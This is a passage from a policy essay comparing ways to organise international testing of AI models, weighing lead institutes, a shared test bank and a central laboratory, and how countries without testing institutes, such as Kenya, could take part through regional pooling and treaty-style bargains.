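A network of lead institutes handles fast releases better than a shared bank or a new central laboratory, because the leads can examine the same model in parallel. With a shared bank, each institute may repeat the work. But a lead such as UK AISI would still depend on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). If the lead for hacking lost access to a model for a month, every country that depended on it would lose the result too.

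Auditors of states don't have to keep up with each model release, because a regulator's powers and staff change more slowly than models do. But if they audit only every few years, they could miss that a regulator's tests have become too easy. They could add a short annual check of whether the regulator has updated its tests.

### Countries without laboratories

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network. Most countries have no institute that could contribute to a test bank, lead on a risk or check a lead's findings. They might reasonably object to a system in which a few rich countries decide what counts as dangerous, particularly if those countries' companies also sell the models.

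The September signatories recognised the problem when they asked for access to expertise in every region. Burnham has since offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. That expertise could help them understand test results, but Britain would still choose the tests and could withdraw the offer.

A central laboratory would deal with this objection best. Every member country could send staff, vote on the laboratory's priorities and receive the same reports as the richest members. The laboratory would need a budget that didn't depend on one government, and a rule that reserved some of its work for risks outside the leading countries, such as safeguards that fail in Swahili. Lead testers could adopt part of this by hosting staff from countries without institutes and letting them read transcripts so they could judge the work.

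Audits could burden these countries, because a government with no developers might have to pay for a regulator just to keep its exporters' access to foreign markets. Trager and colleagues' proposal could reduce the burden by requiring less of countries where nobody trains large models. Small countries can also pool their regulators. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and their neighbours have shared an aviation safety agency since 2007, which gives them access to inspectors that some of them could not afford alone. A regional AI office could test products that local hospitals and banks use, and send a single representative to the international body for all its members.

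The nuclear treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons benefits, including help with civilian nuclear technology, in return for accepting inspections. An AI agreement would probably need a similar bargain, such as cheap access to computing and early warnings about dangerous models. China's proposals already emphasise the first. If Britain's plan offers only standards and audits, many governments may prefer the Chinese organisation, even if it does less testing.
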